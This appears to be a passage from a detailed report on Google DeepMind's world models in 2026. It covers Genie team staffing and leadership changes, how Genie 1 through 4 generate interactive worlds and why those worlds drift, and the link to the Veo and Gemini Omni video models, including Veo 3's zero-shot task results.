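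Seven people were in the top group for all three models: Parker-Holder, Stephen Spencer, Philip Ball, Kristian Holsheimer, Christos Kaplanis, Guy Scully and Jeremy Shar. Three members of the old Generalist Agents list (Harris Chan, Maxime Gazeau and Luyu Wang) had joined the top group by Genie 4. Only the senior staff show a link with robotics. Hadsell and colleagues thanked two leaders of the lab's robotics work, Carolina Parada and Jie Tan, for guidance, but did not identify any of the 92 as roboticists.

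Of those 92 people, 57 appear nowhere in the Genie 3 credits. Many of the other 35 joined after Genie 3 came out. By March 2026 Google DeepMind had revised the Genie 3 credits, adding Rivas to the top group and 16 people to the list of partners below it. Twelve of those 16 became core contributors to Genie 4. The team was therefore growing within about seven months of Genie 3's release, during which Project Genie also launched to subscribers.

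At least one established Gemini researcher also moved toward this work. *World of World Modeling* (Gu, 2026), a set of slides for a Stanford lecture, lists Gu's earlier roles at the lab, which included leading Gemini's multilingual work and training its reasoning, and adds "Veo / Genie" from 2026. Gu's stated philosophy is that researchers should move to a new field when the ratio of remaining impact to top talent becomes low, so he presumably thought world models had plenty of important work left relative to the number of good people doing it. This is only one case, and his slides still list Gemini reasoning as current work.

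### Why 92 names are not 92 staff

Gu's name is missing from the Genie 4 credits, although he lists Genie among his projects for that year. He may have worked mainly on Veo, or on a part of Genie that had not yet shipped. The credits for one model don't list everyone who works on world simulation, or show how long each person worked. A person who spent a month on the sound would count as much as one who spent two years on the whole system.

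The growth from 23 to 92 partly depends on whom the lab chose to call a core contributor. Genie 3 also had a second group of 50 people who developed and refined parts of the project. Genie 4 has a similar group of 78, not counting Holsheimer, whom the lab also listed as a core contributor. With both groups included, the project grew from 73 people to 170, a little more than doubling, while the core group alone quadrupled.

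Even the wider comparison is uneven. At least seven of Genie 4's partners had made the promotional video or sample clips for Genie 3, and the lab credited them separately then. But Genie 4 also depends on Gemini Omni and other Gemini models, and its credits leave out the people who built those models unless they also worked on Genie. A full count of the labour behind Genie 4 would include some share of theirs, and nobody outside Google could say how much.

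Hadsell helps run a group of about 1,200 people. The 92 core contributors would be less than 8 percent of a group that size, and all 170 credited people would be about 14 percent. Not everyone in the credits necessarily belongs to that group, but these rough figures suggest a large research project that involves a small part of the lab.

### The change of leadership in August 2026

Demis Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent, Alphabet, announced a reorganisation of the lab on 5 August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. According to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), this formalised his shift from daily management toward AGI strategy and the scientific uses of AI. Hassabis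 told staff he believed AGI was close. He also planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He is a senior vice president and reports to Pichai.

Hassabis had been the lab's most prominent advocate of world models and had personally welcomed Brooks. He still has a say in AGI strategy, but Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab day to day and so has more influence over which projects get people. Kavukcuoglu is not sceptical of world models, and in May he had called Gemini Omni "a true world model". But when he took over, the next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its original June target, which is a strong reason to move researchers onto Gemini.

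Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the day of the reorganisation after 27 years at the company. He co-founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is an investor and will supply computing power. Noam Shazeer had left for OpenAI in June. Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer were Gemini's three co-leads, and all had left within three months of Omni's launch.

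Those exits could matter more to the plan to turn Gemini into a world model than to Genie. Vinyals had been one of the plan's clearest advocates. Genie's leaders have not left in comparable numbers. Parker-Holder and Fruchter, who led Genie 3, were both near the top of the Genie 4 list in October.

Genie 4 is poor evidence of what Kavukcuoglu will do with the program. The lab announced it only 12 weeks after he took charge, so researchers must have done most of the work while Hassabis was chief executive. Its credits include thanks to both men for their guidance.

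The Genie 4 announcement lists Hadsell first in its acknowledgements. She had been an adviser on Genie 2 and was one of several senior people thanked for guidance on Genie 3. This suggests that she had become the senior executive most closely associated with the project, although the order of names is only a hint. Tim Rocktäschel, Satinder Singh and Adrian Bolton had coordinated and managed the work on Genie 2, and their names came first in the guidance list for Genie 3. None of the three is in the Genie 4 credits. They may have moved to other projects or left the lab, but the credits don't show which.

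### Departures and hiring

Brooks is the clearest loss from world simulation itself. The lab has also lost people who worked on compact world models. Ioannis Antonoglou, a lead author on the MuZero paper, left in 2024 to co-found Reflection AI. David Silver, who co-wrote the paper and is best known for AlphaGo, left in 2026 after nearly 13 years. His London start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

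Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, has hiring and departure figures for the whole lab. It followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, using public information compiled in August 2026, and shared the results with *Fortune*. Nolan reports that in the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one. Google DeepMind did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

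Google DeepMind's latest ratio is only loosely comparable with its rivals'. Zeki's ratios for the other labs were 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic in 2025, while Google DeepMind's is for a quarter that had not ended when Zeki compiled its data. The long decline in Google DeepMind's ratio is harder to dismiss. The lab's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Among those who left in the year before the study, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

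Five current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the exits, including cash offers from rivals, shares in companies not yet public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Some researchers also felt that the push to improve and sell Gemini had displaced open-ended science. That push could hurt world simulation, which is a long-term bet, but it could also help, because Genie now relies on Gemini and has become a product for subscribers.

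Zeki broke the figures down by speciality. People who worked on large language models and multimodal systems made up 19.2 percent of those who left and 15.6 percent of those who joined. These percentages show that such specialists are becoming a smaller share of the staff, but they don't show the net loss that Zeki reported. The number of specialists would fall only if the lab hired fewer than about 1.2 people for every one who left, and its latest ratio was about 2. At that ratio, about 31 specialists would join for every 19 who left.

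The lab also lost ground in computer vision, which world simulation needs, and gained ground in robotics and embodied AI, which are meant to use the results. According to Nolan, Zeki has no separate category for world models. The nearest substitute is the Genie credits, which suggest growth well above the lab's average. Zeki estimates that Google DeepMind's research and engineering staff has grown about 27 percent a year since 2022. That would come to roughly 35 percent over the 15 months between Genie 3 and Genie 4, while the number of people in the two main groups of the Genie credits rose by 133 percent. Looser crediting could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because 57 of the core contributors had no credit of any kind on Genie 3.

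## How do the Genie models generate a world that responds to actions?

The basic loop inside the Genie models stayed much the same between 2024 and 2026. The model takes the frames so far and the player's latest action, predicts the next frame, adds it to the history and repeats. As far as the lab has described the models, they have no separate map of the world or list of the things in it. When a player turns around, whatever appears has to come from earlier frames or from what the model learned in training.

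Google DeepMind has become less open over time about how the Genie models work. It described Genie 1 in a full research paper and Genie 2 in a few short paragraphs, and its accounts of Genie 3 and 4 mostly cover what the models can do. Genie 1 is therefore the best one for understanding the method.

### Genie 1: working out the controls from video

A world model learns from actions and their results, but a video of somebody playing a game doesn't record which buttons they pressed. Paying people to label the actions would be expensive, so Bruce and colleagues trained a network to infer the labels by comparing successive frames of video. These inferred labels are called latent actions.

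The videos came from the internet and showed two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges. A keyword search produced 55 million clips of 16 seconds each. Filtering left 6.8 million clips, about 30,000 hours of video, at 10 frames per second and a resolution of 160 by 90 pixels.

Genie 1 consists of a video tokenizer, a latent action model and a dynamics model. The tokenizer, which has 200 million parameters, compresses video by dividing each frame into patches 4 pixels wide and replacing each patch with a token, one of 1,024 learned codes. The training totals in the paper imply about 920 tokens per frame. Each token takes 10 bits, so a frame shrinks from roughly 346,000 bits of raw colour to 9,200. The tokenizer also uses earlier frames when encoding each new one, so a token can carry some information about movement. In a test on smaller models, this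 produced more realistic video than encoding each frame separately.

The latent action model has 300 million parameters and two halves. Its encoder looks at all the frames so far and also at the next one, so it has already seen the answer. It can pass on only one of eight codes. The decoder receives the earlier frames and the codes, and has to predict the next frame:

aₜ = encoder(x₁, …, xₜ, xₜ₊₁), rounded to one of 8 codes

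x̂ₜ₊₁ = decoder(x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

Here x₁ to xₜ are the frames so far, aₜ is the latent action and x̂ₜ₊₁ is the predicted frame. A choice among eight codes carries 3 bits, which is far too little to describe a picture. Suppose the character is standing at the edge of a pit. The decoder can draw the pit and the sky from the earlier frames, but those frames don't show whether the player is about to jump. Training therefore pushes the encoder to use its code to indicate whether the player jumps.

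Nothing in this procedure identifies the player, though, so the codes could in principle end up describing something else on the screen that moves unpredictably, such as an enemy.

After training, the researchers discard both halves of the latent action model and keep only the eight codes. The player picks one code at each frame and learns by trial which one means "jump". Bruce and colleagues compare this to learning the buttons on a new controller. They found that each code kept its meaning across different starting pictures, even sketches and photographs.

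The researchers also measured how much the codes affected the generated video. They generated video once with the actions inferred from a real clip and once with random actions, then compared both with the real clip after four frames. The version with inferred actions was closer by 1.91 decibels, which means random actions gave roughly 55 percent more error. When the latent action model saw compressed tokens instead of the original pixels, the gap fell to 1.33 decibels, probably because compression had removed some of the movement.

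In a more practical test, the researchers used the latent action model to assign codes to videos of expert play in CoinRun, a platform game the model had almost certainly never seen, and trained a policy to predict those codes. With only 200 expert examples to translate the codes into real controls, the policy scored as well as one trained on the true actions. This is good evidence that the codes capture something close to the controls, at least in a game where one character does most of the moving. A separate 2.5-billion-parameter model trained on robot videos learned codes that consistently moved the arm down, up or left.

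Real action labels are still preferable to inferred ones where they exist. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) describes GenieRedux, an independent reconstruction of Genie 1. One version replaces the latent actions with the true actions of the agent playing the game, which removes the uncertainty of inferring actions.

The dynamics model has 10.1 billion of Genie 1's 10.7 billion parameters. It predicts the tokens of the next frame from the latent actions and the tokens of past frames. During training, it learns to predict hidden tokens, with at least half of the input tokens hidden on average. During play, it fills in the tokens of each new frame over 25 passes, and the tokenizer's decoder then turns them into a picture.

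Genie 1 is a transformer, and transformers work by comparing tokens with one another. Sixteen frames of 920 tokens make 14,720 tokens, so comparing every token with every other would take about 217 million comparisons in each layer. Genie 1 compares each token only with the others in its own frame and with those at the same position in other frames. That takes about 14 million comparisons per layer, and the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of frames rather than to its square.

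Genie 1 was too slow to play comfortably. It generated about one frame per second, so each second of its 10-frame-per-second video took about ten seconds to produce. Its memory covered only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video, so if a character walked away from a ledge for two seconds, the model could generate a different ledge when the character returned.

### Genie 2: diffusion and stronger controls

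Parker-Holder and colleagues describe Genie 2 as an autoregressive latent diffusion model. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then rebuilds it, turns each video frame into a latent frame, which is a compressed numerical version of the picture. The rest of the model computes on these latent frames instead of pixels.

A large transformer learns to predict these latent frames. It has a whole clip available during training, so the designers apply a causal mask, which blocks each frame from using information from later ones. The model is therefore trained under the same condition as in play, when later frames haven't been generated yet. Language models use the same kind of mask.

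The transformer generates a frame by removing noise in steps, as UniSim did, using the past latent frames and the player's key press. The autoencoder turns the result into a picture, and the process repeats with the next key press.

A model like this can produce attractive video while paying too little attention to the keys, because the past frames alone usually make a good prediction possible. Genie 2 counters this with classifier-free guidance. In the standard form of this method, training sometimes withholds the action, so the same network learns to estimate the noise both with and without it. During play, the program makes both estimates and exaggerates the difference:

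ε̂ = ε(no action) + w · [ε(action) − ε(no action)]

Here ε is the estimated noise and w sets the strength of the guidance. The effect is easier to see with positions than with noise. The rolling ball from the first section should reach 24 centimetres if left alone and 21 if tapped. A model that isn't given the action might predict the average, 22.5. With w set to 1, the guided prediction for a tap is 21, the same as without guidance. With w set to 2, it is 22.5 + 2 × (21 − 22.5), or 19.5. Stronger guidance can therefore make a world more responsive but less accurate, as it does here by putting the ball 1.5 centimetres too far to the left.

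The lab's published examples came from the full model, which was too slow for live play. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, a user had to wait for each new frame. Parker-Holder and colleagues also made a distilled version that ran in real time but with lower picture quality. They gave no figures for the gain in speed or the loss in quality.

The announcement also describes the training data only as "a large-scale video dataset" and doesn't explain how the model learned what the keys do. Genie 2 may therefore have relied on recorded key presses, on latent actions like Genie 1's, or on a mixture of the two.

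Genie 2 could remember parts of a scene that had gone out of view and redraw them when the player looked back. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) puts the limit of this memory at around 10 seconds. The lab also published a few failures, including a ghost that appeared in a garden while the player was doing nothing and a character who did parkour when he was supposed to snowboard.

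### Genie 3: about 42 milliseconds a frame

Genie 3 produced 24 frames per second at a resolution of 720p, which normally means 1,280 by 720 pixels. Each frame had 64 times as many pixels as one of Genie 1's, and the model produced frames about 24 times as fast, so it generated roughly 1,500 times as many pixels per second.

At 24 frames per second, the model has about 42 milliseconds per frame to process the player's input and the history, generate the latent frame and convert it to pixels. GameNGen, the neural simulation of DOOM, took 50 milliseconds per frame for a much simpler world, which would be too slow here. Generating several frames at once would allow more time, but a key pressed just after a group had started would have no effect until the next group.

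Genie 3 has to consult earlier frames as it generates new ones, which makes it harder to respond in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that its visual memory reaches back as far as a minute, or 1,440 frames at 24 frames per second. If a player returns to a place after a minute, the model has to find the relevant information among those frames and repeat the search many times per second as new input arrives.

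Genie 1's numbers allow a rough estimate of the computation required. At 920 tokens per frame, which is surely too few for 720p, a minute of history contains about 1.3 million tokens. Comparing each token of a new frame with all of them would take about 1.2 billion comparisons in every layer, on every pass. Genie 1's shortcut would reduce that to about 2.2 million. But in a three-dimensional world, a tree moves to another part of the picture when the camera turns, so the network can't match it to its earlier image by comparing the same position across frames alone.

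DeepMind has not made public how Genie 3 solves this problem. Parker-Holder and Fruchter mention "significant technical breakthroughs" without saying what they were. They confirm that the model is autoregressive and creates the world frame by frame, but they don't give its parameter count, its training data, how far it compresses each frame or how many passes each frame takes. Genie 3 is probably a diffusion model, given what the lab has said about Genie 2 and Genie 4, but they don't call it one.

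Genie 3 also introduced promptable world events, which are changes to a running simulation that a user requests in text. A user can type a request for rain, a new object or another character while exploring. In the notation of the first section, the prediction now depends on the text eₜ as well as on the action:

p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, eₜ)

Users can type events into the world to set up "what if" situations for an agent in training, such as an obstacle that appears without warning. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that the agent does not necessarily perform these events itself and can directly perform only a limited range of actions. For example, a user could type that a door opens, while an agent in the same world might have no way to turn the handle.

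Requested events can also look wrong. When the lab added a herd of deer to a scene in a demonstration, Engadget noted that the deer did not move very realistically.

### Why the worlds drift

Generating a video frame by frame is harder than generating it all at once, according to Parker-Holder and Fruchter, because inaccuracies tend to accumulate. A program that makes a whole clip can adjust the beginning to fit the end, but Genie cannot, because the player has already seen the beginning.

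The growing error in the ball's position, described in the first section, was a small example of this, and the same thing can happen to anything in a generated world. Suppose a tower has four windows and the model draws it with five in one frame. That frame goes into the history, so the model has to predict later frames from some that show four windows and others that show five. Once the older frames have dropped out of memory, all the remaining ones show five.

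Longer memory helps because it keeps the correct frames available for longer. But it keeps the faulty ones too, and long sessions remain hard for a simple statistical reason. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance in each second that a noticeable and lasting error appears, whatever has happened before. The chance of a faultless minute is then 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent, and the chance of two faultless minutes is about 30 percent. To make two minutes as reliable as one, the lab would have to halve the error rate. (The 1 percent is invented for the example. Google DeepMind has not given a rate for Genie 3 or 4.)

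Other methods avoid this kind of drift by storing the scene. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network that gives the colour and density at any point in a space when viewed from a given direction. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs, each with a position and colour. In both cases, the computer works out each view from the same stored scene, so a tower can't gain a window while the player is looking elsewhere.

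A conventional game engine stores even more. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a locked door. The engine records that the door is locked and keeps that record until something changes it. Genie has to work out from past frames whether the door should open, and a locked door often looks just like an unlocked one.

Genie's advantage is that its worlds can change in ways nobody has modelled. A basic NeRF of a forest is static, and someone has to add rules before the trees can sway or fall. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that Genie 3's worlds are "far more dynamic and rich" for this reason. They also describe the model's consistency as emergent, meaning it arose from training and no component was built to enforce it. That is impressive, but it also means there is no part of the program an engineer could inspect to confirm that an object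 will still be there when the user looks back.

Genie 3's worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes, even though its memory reached back only one minute. This can happen when the player keeps looking back at the same things. If the player glances at a tower every 40 seconds, for example, each view adds a new image of it to the history. Consistency is harder to maintain when the player leaves a place for longer than the memory lasts. The lab's best-known illustration doesn't test that case, because it shows the trees beside an ancient building at 0, 20 and 40 seconds, all within one minute.

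### Genie 4: sound and a planner

Before Genie 4 came out, heise online's interview *Like 2021 with LLMs* reported that the model could not yet produce moving people, ambient sound or 4K resolution. Parker-Holder said the team had good ideas for the next few steps. Genie 4 added moving people and ambient sound.

The sound includes background noise, music and speech, and characters can talk to the user or to each other. Hang Qi, one of the project's leaders, said in an interview that a single model predicts the sound and picture together, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026). A separate program that added sound afterwards would have to recognise a footstep in the finished picture before playing its sound. With joint prediction, the same computation produces both the image of the foot landing and the sound of the leaves crunching. However, the lab still lists the accuracy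 of real-time audio as a weakness.

Users can describe a new world in text or supply an image as the first frame. Many of the lab's sample prompts describe the environment and the character separately. While the world is running, users can move the camera, change the weather or add characters.

The larger design change is that other models now help run the simulation. Hadsell and colleagues do not explain how Gemini Omni keeps the worlds realistic. Genie 4 might have started from Omni's trained network, learned from videos that Omni generated, or used Omni in some other way.

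The role of Gemini 3.8 Flash is better documented. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) describes it as a guiding agent that breaks the user's request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and adjusts the steps if the user asks for something unplanned. Popular AI adds that it checks whether each step has happened.

凤凰网 illustrates this with a kitchen fire. After the stove catches fire, smoke should spread, the sprinklers should come on and the people in the room should react. A model that predicts only the next fraction of a second may produce convincing flames and never get to the sprinklers. With a planner, the sequence would go roughly like this:

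1. Gemini turns "the stove catches fire" into a list of events in a sensible order.
2. Genie 4 receives the first event and generates frames that show it.
3. Gemini watches those frames, and once the smoke has appeared it moves on to the sprinklers.
4. If the user types that somebody opens a window, Gemini revises the remaining events.

The planner probably doesn't have to run as fast as the frame rate, since changes such as smoke spreading take seconds. The lab could therefore use a language model that is too slow to run 24 times per second. According to 凤凰网, the researchers call the combination of a language model and a diffusion model a "hybrid world model".

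This arrangement makes Genie 4's demonstrations harder to interpret. When the sprinklers come on, Genie 4 may have learned that fires set off sprinklers, or Gemini's instructions may have included them. The difference hardly matters to users, but it matters a great deal to researchers studying what video models learn about cause and effect. The published clips don't show which explanation is correct. Running the same scenes with the planner switched off would help.

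### The four models compared

| | Genie 1 | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2024 | December 2024 | August 2025 | October 2026 |
| Input | An image, then one of 8 latent actions | An image, then keyboard and mouse | Text, then navigation controls and text events | Text or an image, then navigation controls and text events |
| Resolution | 160 × 90 pixels | 360p | 720p | Not given on the model page |
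| Speed | About 1 frame per second | Real time only in a distilled version | 24 frames per second | Real time; frame rate not given on the model page |
| Duration | Not given | Up to 1 minute, mostly 10 to 20 seconds | A few minutes | A few minutes |
| Memory | 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video | About 10 seconds, according to TechTalks | Up to 1 minute | Not given on the model page |
| Access at launch | Not released | Lab demonstrations | A small group of academics and creators | Trusted testers |

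Genie 1 generates video at the same resolution as its training video. For the project's website, Bruce and colleagues trained a larger decoder that turned the same tokens into 360p video. The lab has said it will release Genie 4 to subscribers through Project Genie, as it did with Genie 3.

Sources disagree about how long Genie 4 runs. Gangwar writes that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌新一代世界模型 Genie 4 发布，可生成 120 秒时长内容*, says that single simulations have grown from about one minute to two. But Hadsell and colleagues say on the lab's model page that Genie 4 can support "a few minutes of continuous interaction".

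The lab used almost the same words about Genie 3 in August 2025, so its descriptions don't clearly show a change in the maximum. Press reports give one minute as the starting point, but the lab said Genie 3 could run for a few minutes. The likely explanation, from 凤凰网 citing The Verge, is that the comparison was with the trial version of Genie 3. If so, users of the new version probably get two minutes, while "a few minutes" describes what the model can support. The lab's wording is the better guide to the model itself, and the reported doubling is weak evidence of a technical advance.

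### How consistent are the worlds in practice?

Google DeepMind concedes that the model still has problems with object permanence, the property that things stay where and as they were while out of view. On the model page, Hadsell and colleagues say that objects and visual details can drift, more noticeably in longer simulations, after several complicated edits, or as the user moves around. People would most want to use the model under those conditions.

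Genie 4 still has four of the limits listed for Genie 3. Both models have difficulty simulating complex interactions between several independent agents, can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, often produce legible text only when the prompt supplies the words, and run for minutes at most. The list for Genie 4 no longer includes the limited range of actions an agent can perform. The lab may have widened that range, but it doesn't say so on the page.

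One of the lab's sample prompts specifies "exactly 2 adorable pink axolotls", repeats "no more", and ends with "Do not mix animal species or add legs!" Another requires that the people in a street not all look identical. These prohibitions suggest that whoever wrote the prompts expected some of these mistakes. They don't prove that Genie 4 makes them often, because long lists of prohibitions are common in prompts for image and video models.

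Early users were mostly impressed. 杨 reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, typed one sentence about a neo-Gothic, brutalist city inhabited by robots and horses, got a world within a minute, and then added a dragon and a friendly otter while it was running. Justine Moore, a venture capitalist at a16z, drove around a generated city in a demonstration she jokingly called "GTA Waymo". Both accounts are good evidence that the model responds to open-ended requests, but neither person reported going back to check whether the buildings had stayed the same.

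凤凰网 describes another user's recording, which begins with a mouse in a suit at a Victorian tea table. The user typed instructions for a porcupine to walk past and for the mouse to grow wings and take off. The mouse flew up and landed on a coffee cup, and the scene stayed coherent as the user steered the mouse with the keyboard. But 凤凰网 says a row of porcupines walked past behind the cup instead of the one requested.

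Viewers on the discussion site Hacker News found more serious faults in the lab's own launch footage, and Popular AI collected three of their observations. A second castle appears during a dragon flight as the camera moves. A castle tower changes from square to round between about 0:29 and 0:40. A motorcyclist in a Hong Kong scene gains a helmet, although the prompt says the driver wears none.

Popular AI acknowledges that these remarks come from people watching a promotional video. They don't show how often such errors occur, but anyone can check them against the video. The tower changes within about 11 seconds of footage, much less than the minute that Genie 3 could already remember. If the footage is continuous, the model had the square tower in its recent history and still drew a round one, so a longer memory alone would not have prevented the mistake. But the lab shortened its demonstration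 sequences, and a cut could hide a longer gap. The helmet error may have a different cause. The same prompt gives the passenger an open-face helmet, which the model may have transferred to the driver.

Popular AI also distinguishes physical plausibility from physical accuracy. A single clip of a bursting watermelon can look right to a viewer without showing whether the model would treat mass and force consistently across hundreds of variations. The lab's launch examples did not come with a reproducible benchmark that compares the model's predictions with measured trajectories.

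Popular AI suggests more informative tests. A tester could put an object behind a wall, walk away, and return to check whether the same object is in the same place. The tester could also repeat a collision while changing one condition at a time, or ask an agent to put something down and find it again after several other tasks. The tester would need to run each test many times and count the failures. The results would be most useful if the tester also varied the time out of view, say from 10 seconds to three minutes. A sharp fall in accuracy at some point would suggest that the model had run out of memory, while a steady decline from the start would point to accumulating errors.

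## What do the video models Veo and Gemini Omni contribute?

Veo and Gemini Omni generate video clips from text, pictures and other material. Users can't steer a clip while it plays, so neither is a world model like Genie. Google DeepMind still counts them as part of its work on world simulation, because a network that learns to predict video has to learn something about how objects move. The lab announced Veo 2 in December 2024, Veo 3 in May 2025 and Omni in May 2026.

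### How a video generator can become a world model

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) summarises the argument for learning from video, which is that a network can't predict the next frame unless it has learned how objects move, that things fall down, and how juice changes the colour of the water it is poured into. The footage needs no action labels, so developers can use far more of it than of robot recordings.

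A generator trained this way estimates what usually happens next. To turn it into an interactive world, developers have to add controls, make it produce frames in order, and speed it up.

Researchers can add controls by giving the trained network an extra input for the user's action and training it further on recordings where the actions are known or inferred. The network has already learned how balls roll and doors swing, so this extra training mainly teaches it what each control does. GameNGen, the neural simulation of DOOM, began in a similar way.

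A typical video generator works on all the frames of a clip together, such as the 192 frames in an eight-second Veo 3 clip. An interactive world can't be generated this way because its later frames depend on keys the user hasn't pressed yet, so developers have to retrain the network to make each frame from earlier ones alone.

Speed is the other obstacle. Users can wait for a video clip, but Genie 3 has only about 42 milliseconds to produce each frame. The usual remedy is distillation, which reduces the number of steps per frame. In *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 papers, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) credit distillation and latent actions with much of the recent progress. They conclude that world models can now replace conventional simulators in interaction and control for certain uses, but that their simulations still aren't guaranteed to obey physical law.

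### From Veo to Genie 3

Google DeepMind has never said that it made Genie 3 by converting Veo in this way. In the Genie 3 announcement, Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that Veo 2 and Veo 3 "exhibit a deep understanding of intuitive physics", and that each Veo and Genie model marked progress on a different aspect of world simulation. They compared Genie 3 with Veo, Genie 2 and GameNGen in a table. The announcement places the models in one line of research, but it doesn't show that they share a network or training data.

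TestingCatalog's *DeepMind debuts Genie 3 to turn text prompts into playable 3D worlds* reports that Genie 3 incorporates advances from the Veo family. That is probably true in a loose sense, because some of Genie 3's main contributors also worked on Google's video generators. Fruchter co-led Veo 2. Others had co-written papers on earlier Google video generators: Ariel Ephrat and Omer Tov on Lumiere, and Agrim Gupta on VideoPoet. By Genie 4, the core group also included Inbar Mosseri and Roni Paiss from Lumiere and José Lezama from VideoPoet.

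These researchers probably brought their methods, and perhaps some code. We can only guess whether Genie 3 started from a trained Veo model.

### What is Gemini Omni?

Google launched Omni on 19 May 2026 together with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast model for running agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI agents and video generation with Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the first version as a transformer that accepts text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound. The lab trained it on all four kinds of data, filtering the videos for quality and safety, removing near-duplicates, and adding text captions at several levels of detail to the audio and video.

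Google's developer documentation *Gemini Omni Flash* (August 2026) gives a clip length of only 3 to 10 seconds for version 1.1, at 24 frames per second and resolutions from 360p to 4K. Users can supply a video of up to 10 seconds to edit or extend.

Gemini Omni differs from Veo mainly in editing. Veo 3.1 worked from prompts and images, as Engadget's *Google's Gemini Omni can generate 'anything from any input,' starting with video* explains, while an Omni user can film something, ask for a change in what happens, and then change the result again. In an example on Google DeepMind's product page, the user moves a violinist to a new setting, makes the violin invisible, and finally switches the camera to an over-the-shoulder view.

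Omni moves video generation into the Gemini family, at least in how Google organises and sells its models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its technical summaries, lists Omni under Gemini. The latest version, Omni 1.2 Flash, is dated 5 November 2026. Veo is under a separate heading for generative models, and its newest entry, Veo 3.1 Lite, dates from April. Google has not said that Omni replaces Veo. Engadget presumed that Omni was the next step, and the lack of a new Veo card since April suggests the same.

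It is less clear how far the two kinds of model have merged internally. The model card says Omni "combines Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models", which could describe one network or several working together. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* is more definite, saying the developer version offers video and text output "in a single model". Kavukcuoglu's launch-time account of joint training also suggests one network. However, a customer who sends a request to a single model can't see how many networks handle it.

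Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Gemini at the time, called Omni a renderer of the world in an interview translated by 凤凰网科技. He said people could give it a picture and an instruction as specific as "move forward", then watch it simulate that action. He said this did not quite match an older definition of a world model, in which the model compresses video into a compact set of concepts, such as objects and their motions.

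This meets the definition in the first section in a limited way, since the prediction depends on an action. But the user can act only between clips. A driver in an Omni simulation would turn the wheel once and then watch several seconds of finished video before turning it again.

The link from Omni to Genie 4 is better supported than the one from Veo to Genie 3, because Hadsell and colleagues state it outright, though they don't say how it works. Omni and Genie 4 both generate pictures and sound together, which would make sense if Genie 4 had started from Omni's trained network, but two teams in one lab could also have built that feature separately. Staff overlap adds only a little evidence. For example, Mohammad Babaeizadeh, whom Lanquist (2026) interviewed as a member of the Omni team, had been thanked for his insights in the Genie 3 credits a year earlier.

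### What Veo 3 can do without special training

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested how much Veo 3 had learned beyond making attractive clips. They gave it a first frame and a written instruction, and checked whether the resulting video carried out the task. "Zero-shot" means that the model received no extra training or worked examples for the task. Of the 18,384 videos they generated, 744 covered 62 varied tasks, with 12 attempts at each. The rest covered seven tasks that they measured more carefully, mostly by comparing Veo 3 with Veo 2.

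The table gives a selection from the 62 tasks.

| Task | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 100% |
| Show a person laying a vase on its side | 100% |
| Zoom in on someone at a window, then return to the same view | 100% |
| Release a rock in water | 83% |
| Release a bottle cap in water | 58% |
| Drive a toy robot to a marked area | 58% |
| Drop objects on Earth | 50% |
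| Drop objects on the Moon | 50% |
| Light a Bunsen burner under a material | 25% |
| Lead a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 17% |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 8% |
| Rotate two metal balls in one hand | 8% |

In another of the seven measured tasks, a red circle had to slide along a maze's white paths to a green circle without crossing a wall, and a program checked every frame for illegal moves. Veo 3 solved 78 percent of 5×5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes written as text characters, but it did worse on 9×9 mazes and had difficulty with mazes shown as pictures.

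Wiedemer and colleagues compare this to how language models reason in written steps. A video model works through the problem frame by frame, which they call a "chain of frames". Hassabis has suggested that a system might plan with visuals instead of text, which would depend on an ability like this.

Veo 3 did less well on other reasoning tests, such as visual analogies, which show how one object changes and require the model to change another in the same way. It could handle changes of colour and size, but on rotations and reflections it scored below the 33 percent expected from random guessing. Taking the most common answer from several attempts made the result worse, so the errors were systematic. Veo 3 usually rotated or reflected the object, but along the wrong axis.

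### What the scoring hides

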